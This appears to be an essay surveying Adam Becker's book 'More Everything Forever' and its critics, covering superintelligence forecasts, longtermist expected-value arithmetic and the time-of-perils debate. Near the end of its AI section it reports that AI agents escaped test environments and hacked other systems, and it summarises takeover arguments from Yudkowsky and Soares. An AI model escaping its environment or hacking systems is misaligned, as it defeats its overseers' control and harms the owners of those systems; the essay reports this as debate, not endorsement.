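# Adam Becker's "More Everything Forever" and the replies to it

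## The book, its author and the people it attacks

*More Everything Forever* is a book by the American science journalist Adam Becker. Basic Books published it in the United States on 22 April 2025, and Hachette UK lists the British edition for 8 May. Becker criticises a vision of the future, promoted by several of the world's richest people, in which trillions of humans live in space, free of ageing and death, and are served by superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task). He argues that no good evidence supports this vision and that pursuing it would be immoral. He also thinks that talking about it distracts from problems such as climate change and gives billionaires a flattering reason to hold on to power. The book attacks billionaires, philosophers and bloggers, and some people who share their interests have written replies.

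Becker holds a doctorate in astrophysics from the University of Michigan and an undergraduate degree in philosophy and physics from Cornell, according to Goodreads' page for *More Everything Forever*. He is a visiting scholar at Berkeley's Office for History of Science and Technology. He told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he knew before starting the doctorate that he would probably leave academia. He regards explaining science to the public as part of doing science. His first book, *What Is Real?*, was about the meaning of quantum physics and how one interpretation came to dominate the field.

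Becker first meant his second book to show only that technology leaders hold mistaken views about science, from biology to the physics of space travel. He added the philosophy as he wrote, according to David Wood (2025), one of his fiercest critics, who draws on another interview with Becker in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*.

### The movements

The rationalists are the community that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and the forum LessWrong. They want to reason better, and one of their favourite tools is Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. They also worry about AI. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Henry Farrell (2025) recounts how Yudkowsky and others first hoped to find techniques that would keep a superhuman AI on humanity's side, then grew steadily more pessimistic.

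Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and work. Its early recommendations were modest and concrete, such as funding mosquito nets. Some of its leading philosophers later moved towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation to a pre-industrial state would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived it.

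Both movements draw on an older idea, the Singularity, which is a predicted point at which self-improving technology changes the world faster than humans can follow. It is usually expected to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Such a system could design a better system, which could then design an even better one.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put all this and more under one label, TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of human biology), extropianism (a branch of transhumanism whose followers hope to beat death by freezing bodies and copying minds into computers), singularitarianism, cosmism (a school of thought with Russian roots about mastering nature and settling space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Becker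 gives the acronym little space and prefers his own phrase, "the ideology of technological salvation". In a review, *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Richard Jones, who published an e-book against transhumanism in 2016, says believers share the view that every human problem reduces to a technological one and that solving those problems will be immensely profitable. They also expect technology to let them escape ageing and death.

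Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who reviewed the whole book on Goodreads, thinks that treating these groups as one reveals more about Becker than about the groups. He compares it with the middle of the twentieth century, when Stalin classed democracies with fascists as two kinds of capitalism, Hitler classed liberals with communists, and the democracies classed fascists with communists as totalitarians. Each grouping was partly true, and each suited the side that made it. The comparison is a good one, though Becker's grouping has a documented history behind it. Farrell describes people who argued on the same websites and met at the same gatherings, and he traces the founding of OpenAI to believers in a coming Singularity. Still, people with a common history can reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants the development of advanced AI halted, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology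 to advance as fast as it can, so an argument that defeats one of them may not apply to the other.

### The introduction and six chapters

The book opens with Yudkowsky, who hopes for perfect health, immortality and at least a mansion with robot servants for everyone. He expects extinction if humanity gets AI wrong.

Becker then discusses effective altruism and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*. The first chapter also covers the movement's interest in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what humans want) and its influence on Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud.

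Chapter 2, "Machines of Loving Grace", is about Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularized the Singularity. Kurzweil predicts that human consciousness will exist in digital form by 2045. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, this forecast rests on a specious understanding of exponential progress. Becker links Kurzweil's hopes to his father's early death.

The third chapter, "Paperclip Golem", returns to Yudkowsky and also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The title refers to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only instruction is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

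In Chapter 4, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", Becker visits Trajan House, an Oxford building where several effective altruist organisations had offices. There he meets Anders Sandberg, a futurist who wears a medallion marking his plan to have his body frozen after death. He also interviews Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Del Río Rodríguez's EA Forum post, *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, gives the fullest account of the chapter, covering Becker's argument that longtermists play down climate change and his objections to their arithmetic about future people.

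In "Dumpster Fire Space Utopia", Becker turns to the billionaires. He discusses Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's expectation that AI will solve global warming, and Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans to settle space.

The last chapter, "Where No One Has Gone Before", is partly a memoir of a childhood spent on science fiction. Becker describes a dinner at which people who work in AI debated how many years remained until AGI, though no one at the table had a definition of it. He also told this story to Benjamin Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*. Becker ends the chapter by proposing to tax billionaires out of existence. Logan Kedzie, who reviewed the book mostly favorably on Goodreads, thought this chapter should have come first, because Becker doesn't explain the pattern that connects the other chapters until this one.

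### How Becker built his case

Becker sought interviews with the people he criticises, and an appendix lists who accepted and who declined. Ord, Sandberg and Yudkowsky spoke to him, but MacAskill did not. The interviews seem to have helped those who gave them. Kedzie found that they come across as reasonable even where they may be wrong. Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer, sees mostly assertion and indignation in the book, but concedes that Becker is not very vicious about the interviewees and that Becker tries and fails to dislike Sandberg.

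Becker counters these figures with experts of his own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticizes surveys about AI risk for using unrepresentative samples and not defining AGI. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that existential risk will fall close to zero once humanity gets through the present dangerous period. Del Río Rodríguez suspects that Thorstad is the main source for the chapter on effective altruism, and credits him with making it less personal than the one on the rationalists. On climate, Becker relies on the researchers Luke Kemp and Andrew Watson. Mitchell's endorsement is among those the publisher prints on Page-A-Day's listing for *More Everything Forever*, so her praise comes from someone who took part in the book.

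Readers who disagree about the book describe its chapters in nearly the same way. In *Book Review*, the political scientist Dave Karpf admires how Becker first explains an idea more clearly than its believers do and then refutes it. Del Río Rodríguez also sees a fairly neutral summary followed by a refutation, but he thinks Becker simplifies the arguments and chooses critics who suit his case. Which of them is right depends on the chapter. Becker's own training lets him check claims about Mars or exponential growth, but on the ethics of future generations or the prospects of AI, his conclusions depend heavily on which experts he chooses to believe.

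### The press

Most professional reviewers liked the book. Ashley Yeager, in Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, called it deeply researched and was convinced by Becker's argument that technology cannot settle political and social problems. The journal Science ran a favourable review by Alex Gomez-Marin (2025), *More Everything Forever*, four days before the book's publication. Ordinary readers liked it at least as much. More than four in five of about 1,700 Goodreads ratings were four or five stars.

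The Atlantic's reviewer was more guarded. Extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, include the line about a "much-needed reality check" that the publisher now uses in its advertising, but they also suggest that the argument "occasionally goes too far", since not all technologists are as blinkered as Becker sometimes implies. Pete, a much more hostile reader on Goodreads, similarly wanted to know what working AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think of effective altruism and the rationalists. Becker never really shows how far such people share the philosophies he describes. The complaint seems fair, because interviews and published writings can establish what Kurzweil or Musk believes but are a poor guide to the beliefs of the engineers who build the systems.

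The strongest praise came from Karpf, who called the book a masterclass and its second chapter the most thorough demolition of Kurzweil's Singularity he had seen in print. His praise deserves somewhat less weight because he describes Becker as a friend in a later post, *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Jones's approval may carry more weight on technical matters, because he had spent two decades arguing with transhumanists about nanotechnology. He judged Becker "quite fair to the protagonists" but rather too dismissive of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Farrell, another admirer, points out that the book is about AI as a myth and contains little about AI as a working technology.

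### The people who replied

Four critics have answered Becker at some length.

- **Manuel Del Río Rodríguez** wrote the EA Forum post on chapter 4 and has been publishing notes on the other chapters on his Substack. He is an unexpected defender of the movement, since he describes himself as neither a longtermist nor a utilitarian.
- **David Wood** is a futurist and the author of *The Singularity Principles*. He shares Becker's low opinion of several technology leaders and thinks him dangerously wrong about AI.
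- **Milan Ćirković**, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, reviewed the book for the Journal of Posthuman Studies in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), together with a book by the critic Adam Kirsch. He treats Kirsch as a sincere inquirer and Becker as a pamphleteer.
- **Manny**, a Goodreads reviewer who works in AI and once lived in Silicon Valley, recommends the book warmly. His one serious objection is to its account of what current AI can do.

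The book's critics object to it on different grounds. Manny and Wood, for instance, accept that colonising Mars is far harder than Musk supposes, while Ćirković defends space settlement outright. LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum, has had little discussion of the book.

Becker does not appear to have answered any of the four, but he has continued to argue with his original targets. Later in 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

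A paperback is due on 26 January 2027. Page-A-Day lists it at 400 pages, against 384 for the hardcover, with a new blurb and no mention of a revised text or an added chapter. Becker told Hendrix that he handed in his final edits two or three days before the American election of November 2024 and afterwards changed only a word or two, including a line to record that J. D. Vance had won the vice presidency. Unless the publisher has left a revision unannounced, the paperback's text will be more than two years old when it comes out, which matters most for the chapters on AI.

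## Is superintelligent AI imaginary?

Becker objects to the reasons people give for expecting superintelligence, mostly in the chapters on Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, but offers no single proof that it cannot exist. He argues that exponential trends end and that innovation only seems to be speeding up. He denies that intelligence is one quantity that engineers can increase, and points out how little anyone understands the brain. In his view, language models produce text without thinking. Wood reports that the book calls the Singularity "unscientific", "specious", "imaginary" and "hypothetical", and replies that Becker is refuting strawmen rather than the real concerns. But Becker's opponents believe different things, so an objection that doesn't apply to one of them may still apply to another.

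### Moore's law and the memory of progress

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil treats this trend, known as Moore's law, as one case of a general rule that technology improves exponentially. Becker replies that Moore's law will meet "the fate of all exponential trends: they end", a line Karpf quotes with approval. Becker adds that Moore himself expected the trend to end.

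Becker also thinks the general acceleration is an illusion, because people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. In Karpf's summary, our recollection of past innovations is logarithmic. Suppose a list of great inventions has equal numbers of entries from the last ten years, the ninety years before that, and the nine hundred years before that. The gaps between entries then shrink towards the present, even if inventions came at a constant rate. Someone who made such a list in 1700 would have found the same apparent acceleration leading up to 1700.

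This seems right about lists of milestones, but it does not apply to quantities that people measured at the time, such as transistors per chip or a model's test scores.

Wood replies that the shape of the curve doesn't matter. He argues that engineers can still design better chips, find or manufacture more training data, invent new architectures and combine neural networks with step-by-step reasoning. He sees no reason why the human brain should be the upper limit. He cares about the point at which AI systems begin to improve the design of further AI systems, which uneven progress could still reach.

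Kurzweil does base dated forecasts on exponential curves, so Becker is answering a view that a real opponent holds. But the end of Moore's law would not by itself show that superintelligent AI is "imaginary". Becker also needs a reason to think that progress will stop before reaching superintelligence. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years and then stops has still grown about a thousandfold, and we can't predict how large it will get just from knowing that it will stop. Wood reports Becker's remark that quantum computers speed up only certain tasks, but that rules out only one way around the limits of ordinary chips.

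### One scale of intelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence often rank minds on a single scale, with Einstein near the top and future machines far above him, which Becker thinks is a mistake. He discussed with Riley the investor Peter Thiel's idea of making physicists work on AI or longevity instead of physics. Becker said there is no reason to expect a world-class string theorist to make a good longevity researcher, even after retraining.

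In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones fully agrees with Becker that definitions of AGI are also slippery. Jones recalls that a decade ago, anyone discussing AGI would have assumed it meant a machine with agency and some sort of consciousness. Becker quotes a current working definition that requires only a machine that can reproduce any economically productive human activity. A company could meet this much weaker definition without building anything like the machine people once had in mind.

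Wood calls the single scale another strawman. He says the danger from AI does not depend on *g*, psychologists' name for a general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. He imagines chimpanzees reassuring one another that they will stay in control of their future because no "h parameter" sums up the ways in which humans outperform them.

But some of Becker's targets do reason the way he describes. Farrell quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hoping for "pure intelligence" and a "country of geniuses in a data center". Yudkowsky's early forecasts also relied on the ladder. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, says Yudkowsky expected AI to cross the gap between a village idiot and Einstein quite fast, and was quite wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ladish's remark in *More Reactions to If Anyone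 Builds It, Everyone Dies* and partly accepts it, but still thinks the crossing will take years rather than decades.

Becker's objection counts against the expectation of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, but it is a much weaker argument against the danger itself. Chimpanzees would be no better off if humans were mediocre at some of the things chimpanzees do well.

### Copying the brain

According to Wood, Becker argues that superintelligence would require a complete understanding of the human brain and a minutely detailed copy of it. Becker considers this difficult because single neurons seem to carry out significant computation internally, other types of brain cell contribute to intelligence, and brain scanning has made little progress in recent years. Wood replies that the rise of deep neural networks since 2012 has made all this irrelevant, because engineers now train AI systems, which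 acquire abilities that nobody specified in detail.

The obstacles are serious for Kurzweil, who hopes to move human minds into computers, which requires copying brains. Jones adds that the plan relies on tiny robots that can read the state of a brain, and that calling these "unproven technology" would be an understatement. The complexity of neurons has little bearing on Yudkowsky's fear, because the machines he fears would think nothing like people.

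In his interview with Riley, Becker says it is worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything that humans do, and that he doesn't regard the quest to build AI as foolish or doomed. He doesn't make brain-copying a condition. He objects to the naive ideas of intelligence in the subcultures he describes. This position is milder than the one Wood attacks, so either Wood has overstated the book or Becker is more careful in conversation.

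The milder position also helps Becker against Ćirković, who accuses him of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or very far off, can consistently want regulation. Even someone who thinks it is impossible can want regulation, because companies can do damage while pursuing it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI, but that the attempt may still hurt people.

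### Text without thought

Becker told Riley that the naive view of intelligence has produced a machine that writes "automatic text" and repeats human biases. Jones reports that Becker insists language models cannot become AGI in the older sense of a machine with a mind and motives of its own. People who sense a mind behind ChatGPT's answers are finding meaning in random patterns, as others find Elvis Presley's face in burnt toast.

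Becker supports this with an anecdote, which a Goodreads reviewer called zed retells. He asked a model whether the Great Wall of China is the only artificial structure visible from Spain. The answer he got was that the Eiffel Tower is visible from Spain and that the Rock of Gibraltar is man-made. Becker expected the error to be gone by the time the book appeared, so the anecdote is a poor guide to later models.

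This part of the book surprised Manny, the Goodreads reviewer who works in AI. Manny says Becker "tamely repeated" the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender popularized the phrase, which describes systems that string words together by probability without understanding the words. Writing in October 2025, Manny reported using AI for programming every day, like millions of others, and finding it "shockingly good". Manny also cited two techniques that had made the models far more powerful: chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and retrieval, in which it looks up documents first.

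Manny suspects that ethical objections to AI lead Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna to argue that it doesn't work, and that Becker relied too heavily on Gebru. The claim about motives is a guess, but Manny is right to separate whether AI works from whether it is ethical, since a technology can work very well and still be wrong to build.

The word "thinking" also needs a careful definition. If it means conscious experience, a model's skill at programming proves little, and Becker may well be right. If it means working through an unfamiliar problem to a correct answer, the evidence was against him when Manny wrote and is much stronger now. Becker's case against superintelligence depends on a claim about what AI will be able to do, and only the second meaning is relevant to that claim.

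### The review of Yudkowsky and Soares

Becker returned to the subject in his Atlantic review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that nobody should build one. Becker writes that such prophets "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem, and that their book belongs to the same "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, by the religion scholar Russell P. Johnson, quotes both phrases and explains how doomsaying might serve those interests. Stories of an AI apocalypse make the technology look powerful and inevitable, and some people who hear them decide to build it first because they believe they are the right people to control it.

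OpenAI's history fits this account. As Farrell tells it, the founders didn't trust commercial firms to handle the Singularity, but the company then needed enormous sums from commercial backers to improve its GPT models.

But a prediction can be true even if it helps the wrong people. Zvi makes a similar complaint about many of the book's reviewers, and repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's advice to ask whether the title's claim is correct. In this round-up, his second, he answers Gary Marcus, Clara Collier and William MacAskill, among others, but doesn't mention Becker.

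In a recorded conversation, Becker and Karpf discussed what had annoyed them both about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One complaint Karpf highlights is that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence and dismiss the problem. The omission makes their book vaguer than it should be, but it may not damage the central argument much, at least in Zvi's version. Zvi starts from the possibility that superintelligence could arrive soon. He argues that such a system would in effect pursue some goal and rearrange the world to achieve it, in ways unlikely to leave room for humans. If its builders had made a mistake, they would find out too late to correct it. Every step is open to dispute, but a critic would do better to ask how single-mindedly such systems would pursue goals, or whether people would really get only one chance to build them safely, than to ask for a definition.

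Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the book deeply flawed. He objected that existing AIs have shown no malice and that its scenario strings together too many unlikely events. Zvi replies that indifference would be enough to kill people, and that a capable AI would have other plans ready if one failed. Marcus grants more than Becker does, accepting that nobody can rule out a rogue AI, that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that superintelligence might come relatively soon.

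Wood thinks Becker never addresses this sort of uncertainty. He says that when AI safety researchers decline to name a precise probability of catastrophe, Becker treats "uncertain" as if it meant "unconcerned", and that when two experts disagree, Becker always sides with the sceptic. Wood compares this to citing disagreements among climate forecasts as a reason to delay cutting emissions, an argument Becker despises.

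Becker's interviews suggest a more reasonable motive. He told Riley that the people he criticises claim special access to the truth and take comfort from it, so he is partly objecting to false certainty. Zvi agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. But uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt forecasts of safety as forecasts of doom, and Wood is right that Becker tends to apply it only to forecasts of doom. The climate comparison is weaker. Scientists had measured warming and understood its cause for decades, while in 2024 the case for catastrophe from AI still relied mostly on argument.

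Becker comes close to that case himself in the Riley interview, when he asks why a data centre full of Einsteins would work for the company that had it. His point is about slavery, since the company might have to threaten to switch them off. AI safety researchers ask the same question because they doubt the threat would work.

### AI since the book

Becker finished his text in November 2024, and later results have weakened his claims about capability. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A system that merely recombined familiar phrases could not have reached that score.

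Many others shared Becker's low expectations. Farrell noted in June 2025 that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that current approaches would soon lead to self-improving AGI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, roughly the period since the book came out. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders, whose predictions Becker treats with most suspicion, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

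His argument about exponentials has a more mixed record:

- **Chips.** Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The figure for 2023 was roughly sixfold. Growth has slowed, as Becker would expect, but it remains much faster than Moore's law, partly because it counts the number of chips sold as well as their quality.
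- **Algorithms.** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than public estimates had typically assumed. This supports Wood's view that AI can improve while older hardware trends fade, although Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.
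- **Pretraining loss.** This number measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The AI evaluator METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

Selective memory can't explain the last of these, because OpenAI recorded the figures. They refute the idea that AI has stalled or that language models can only parrot, but they don't settle whether superintelligence will arrive. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer, so strong results there may not carry over to work that nobody can mark right or wrong.

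Becker can no longer call loss of control purely hypothetical. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to investigate both companies. Still, these incidents were far less serious than human extinction, and they are weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave.

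Opinion has begun to shift among people who share Becker's politics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that the left had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and quoted a left-wing writer who insisted that language models will never understand anything. By September 2026 The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, had published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

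It is possible to doubt that superintelligence is coming without denying that AI is progressing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes society. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks. Becker could adopt this position and keep nearly all of his political argument, but he would have to give up his account of what language models can do.

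## Longtermism, effective altruism and the climate dispute

Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming may still think it worth guarding against. Longtermists argue that so many people could live in the future that even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. In his fourth chapter, Becker argues that these calculations are too unstable to guide anyone, and he rejects the ethics behind them. He also accuses Toby Ord and William MacAskill of playing down climate change, contrary to the views of scientists. His critics regard this accusation as his main factual error.

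### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

Suppose that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and that a project costing $1 million cuts the chance of extinction by 10^-10, or one in ten billion. On average, the project saves a million future lives, at a dollar each. If it cuts the chance by only 10^-16, it saves one life on average, for a million dollars. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, because no experiment or historical record covers effects that small. Yet which one is used determines whether the project looks better than almost any charity or worse than buying mosquito nets.

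This is the instability Becker objects to, according to Del Río Rodríguez. Becker also brings up Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger gets Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward the next day.

A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's review unintentionally illustrates the instability. The commenter asks whether another species would eventually replace humans if they went extinct, and assumes that this would take 66 million years on average, roughly the time from the last mass extinction to the evolution of humans, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no replacement evolves in time is then e^(-1000/66), or about 2.6 × 10^-7, which the comment mislabels as the chance of recovery. On these assumptions, a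 permanent loss is almost four million times less likely than human extinction, but the 66-million-year figure comes from a single case.

Instability and Pascal's mugging are different problems, and a longtermist can avoid instability by accepting the mugging. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible happy people. Even a 0.01% chance that this figure is right gives 10^48 expected people. Cutting the risk by 10^-10 is then worth 10^38 lives, and cutting it by 10^-16 is worth 10^32. Either number far outweighs every present-day cause, so it no longer matters which probability is correct.

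The same blogger thinks the expected value of reducing existential risk is infinite. Arepo, in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, points out that every other choice would then have infinite expected value too, since any choice leaves some chance of the infinite payoff. Arepo also suspects that putting numbers on everything biases people against extreme probabilities, because people find it hard to assert very small ones even when they are right.

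A project may also have the opposite of its intended effect. If it raises the risk of extinction by 10^-10, the original calculation gives a loss of a million lives. Arepo worries that this could happen with AI safety, because some proposed strategies involve racing China and the money might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament. This objection is stronger than Becker's, because the larger the potential payoff, the more harm a project does if it backfires.

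Some estimates of AI risk come from surveys. Melanie Mitchell criticizes these surveys for their samples and for not defining AGI. She also objects that they collect speculative guesses, whereas climate science has measurements and a consensus. Her criticism is a good reason not to treat the surveys as measurements of risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. AI experts have recently underestimated how fast the technology would improve, so their guesses can be wrong in either direction.

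### Utilitarianism

Becker blames these sums on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. He calls it "ethical Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers to get more work out of them. Becker also rejects the total view, which ranks populations by adding up everyone's well-being. It implies what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

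Becker also cites Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and compares utilitarians with Lenin and Mao, who sacrificed people for a supposed greater good. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, an admiring review of the book, similarly describes longtermists as wanting to bring future people into existence "regardless of the cost for living humans now".

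Del Río Rodríguez thinks this shows ignorance or bad faith. He says most utilitarians believe that people should almost always respect rules and social norms and cultivate honesty and trustworthiness, and that they look beyond the immediate results of a single act. This is a good answer to the comparison with Lenin and Mao, but not to Becker's complaint about priorities. An honest longtermist still has to decide whether to spend a million dollars on malaria or on AI, and norms of honesty don't help with that decision.

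Del Río Rodríguez dislikes Pascal's mugging as much as Becker does, but considers it almost unavoidable for anyone who combines utilitarian premises with what he calls "bullshit probabilities". He doesn't think Becker can refute those premises from outside. He adds that large numbers are also a problem for people who believe in firm moral rules. Killing one person to save five seems wrong, but most people would accept it at some point if the number saved rose to 50, 100 or 100,000. That may be so, but someone who would break a rule to save 100,000 people in front of them need not act on a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving people who may never exist.

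David Mathers, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, makes a better version of this point. He thinks strange conclusions about indirect ways of doing good threaten any moral theory that ranks outcomes by how good they are, including theories that also protect rights or let people favour their families. So Becker can't avoid the problem just by giving up utilitarianism, because he also has to reject invented probabilities or deny that adding happy people makes the world better.

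### The time of perils

Thorstad gives Becker an argument that holds even if utilitarianism is right. He developed it at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, one of the organisations in the building Becker visited. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and finds that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

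The simplest version of the model shows why. It assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. With a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century. With a risk of 1%, humanity can expect 100 centuries, and the same cut is worth one century. Neither gain is astronomically large, and pessimists should expect less from each cut because a later disaster will probably destroy whatever they save.

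Longtermists can avoid this result with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calls this "a questionable empirical assumption". In an EA Forum *Summary* of that paper, the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk afterwards is below 1% per century, and each century is more valuable than the one before.

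Becker quotes Thorstad's remark that a future of a billion years would require an average annual risk no higher than one in a billion, which "just doesn't seem plausible". Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century works out at about 1.8 in 1,000 per year, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of almost two million and stay that low. Thorstad doubts that treaties or a world government could achieve this. He finds it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent systems would foresee and prevent nearly every future danger.

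A commenter under Del Río Rodríguez's review, who sympathises with many of Becker's criticisms, thinks settling other planets could reduce the risk enough. If humanity has n self-sustaining settlements, each with an independent annual extinction risk of 10^-5, the chance of losing them all in one year is 10^(-5n). (The comment has the exponent wrong, but its worked figure is correct.) Two settlements bring the risk down to one in ten billion. They could also die out in different years, as the commenter admits, but an advanced civilisation could probably found new ones within a few years. Arepo argues in another thread that spreading to other planets is a far better source of safety than qualities such as wisdom, which are hard to define.

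The calculation assumes that no single disaster can destroy every settlement. If such a disaster has an annual probability c, the total annual risk is about c + 10^(-5n). More settlements shrink only the second term, so the total can never fall below c. With so many settlements that the second term hardly matters, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years depends on c as follows:

| Annual risk of a shared disaster (c) | Chance of surviving a billion years |
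|---|---|
| 10^-7 | about 4 in 10^44 |
| 10^-8 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 10^-9 | 37% |
| 10^-10 | 90% |

The whole dispute therefore depends on c. The commenter's examples of a shared disaster include war, hostile AI and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light. The commenter expects that within a few centuries AI will either have caused such a disaster or pose almost no danger. Matthew Rendall, who defends space settlement against Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, thinks the answer depends on whether interstellar "death rays" are feasible.

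Mathers thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the risk will fall below one in 100,000 per century once humanity has about 60 colonies, partly because disasters cannot travel faster than light. That limit, one in ten million per year, is still a hundred times Thorstad's threshold, but Mathers expects a much lower risk with a thousand colonies. He also thinks people may never settle other stars if nobody on Earth gains from it.

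Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a shared risk of 10^-7 from one of 10^-10. Thorstad's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who simply assumes a billion-year future, though it doesn't show that such a future is impossible. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in the same blog post, replies that longtermists don't need such a future to be probable, since even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes would be enough. He is right about how expected values work, but someone still has to justify 1% rather than a far smaller number, so Becker's complaint about invented probabilities still applies.

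Effective altruists disagree about whether anyone has answered Thorstad. Mathers (2025) put the question to the EA Forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. A commenter who knows Thorstad well replied that others had refuted every important argument before Thorstad made it. Mathers finds it "disturbing" that leading organisations seem to have ignored Thorstad's work, though he thinks Thorstad sometimes pushes his points too far. Becker's critics accuse him of picking convenient experts, but some effective altruists take Thorstad, one of the experts he picked, very seriously.

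### Is Becker right about climate science?

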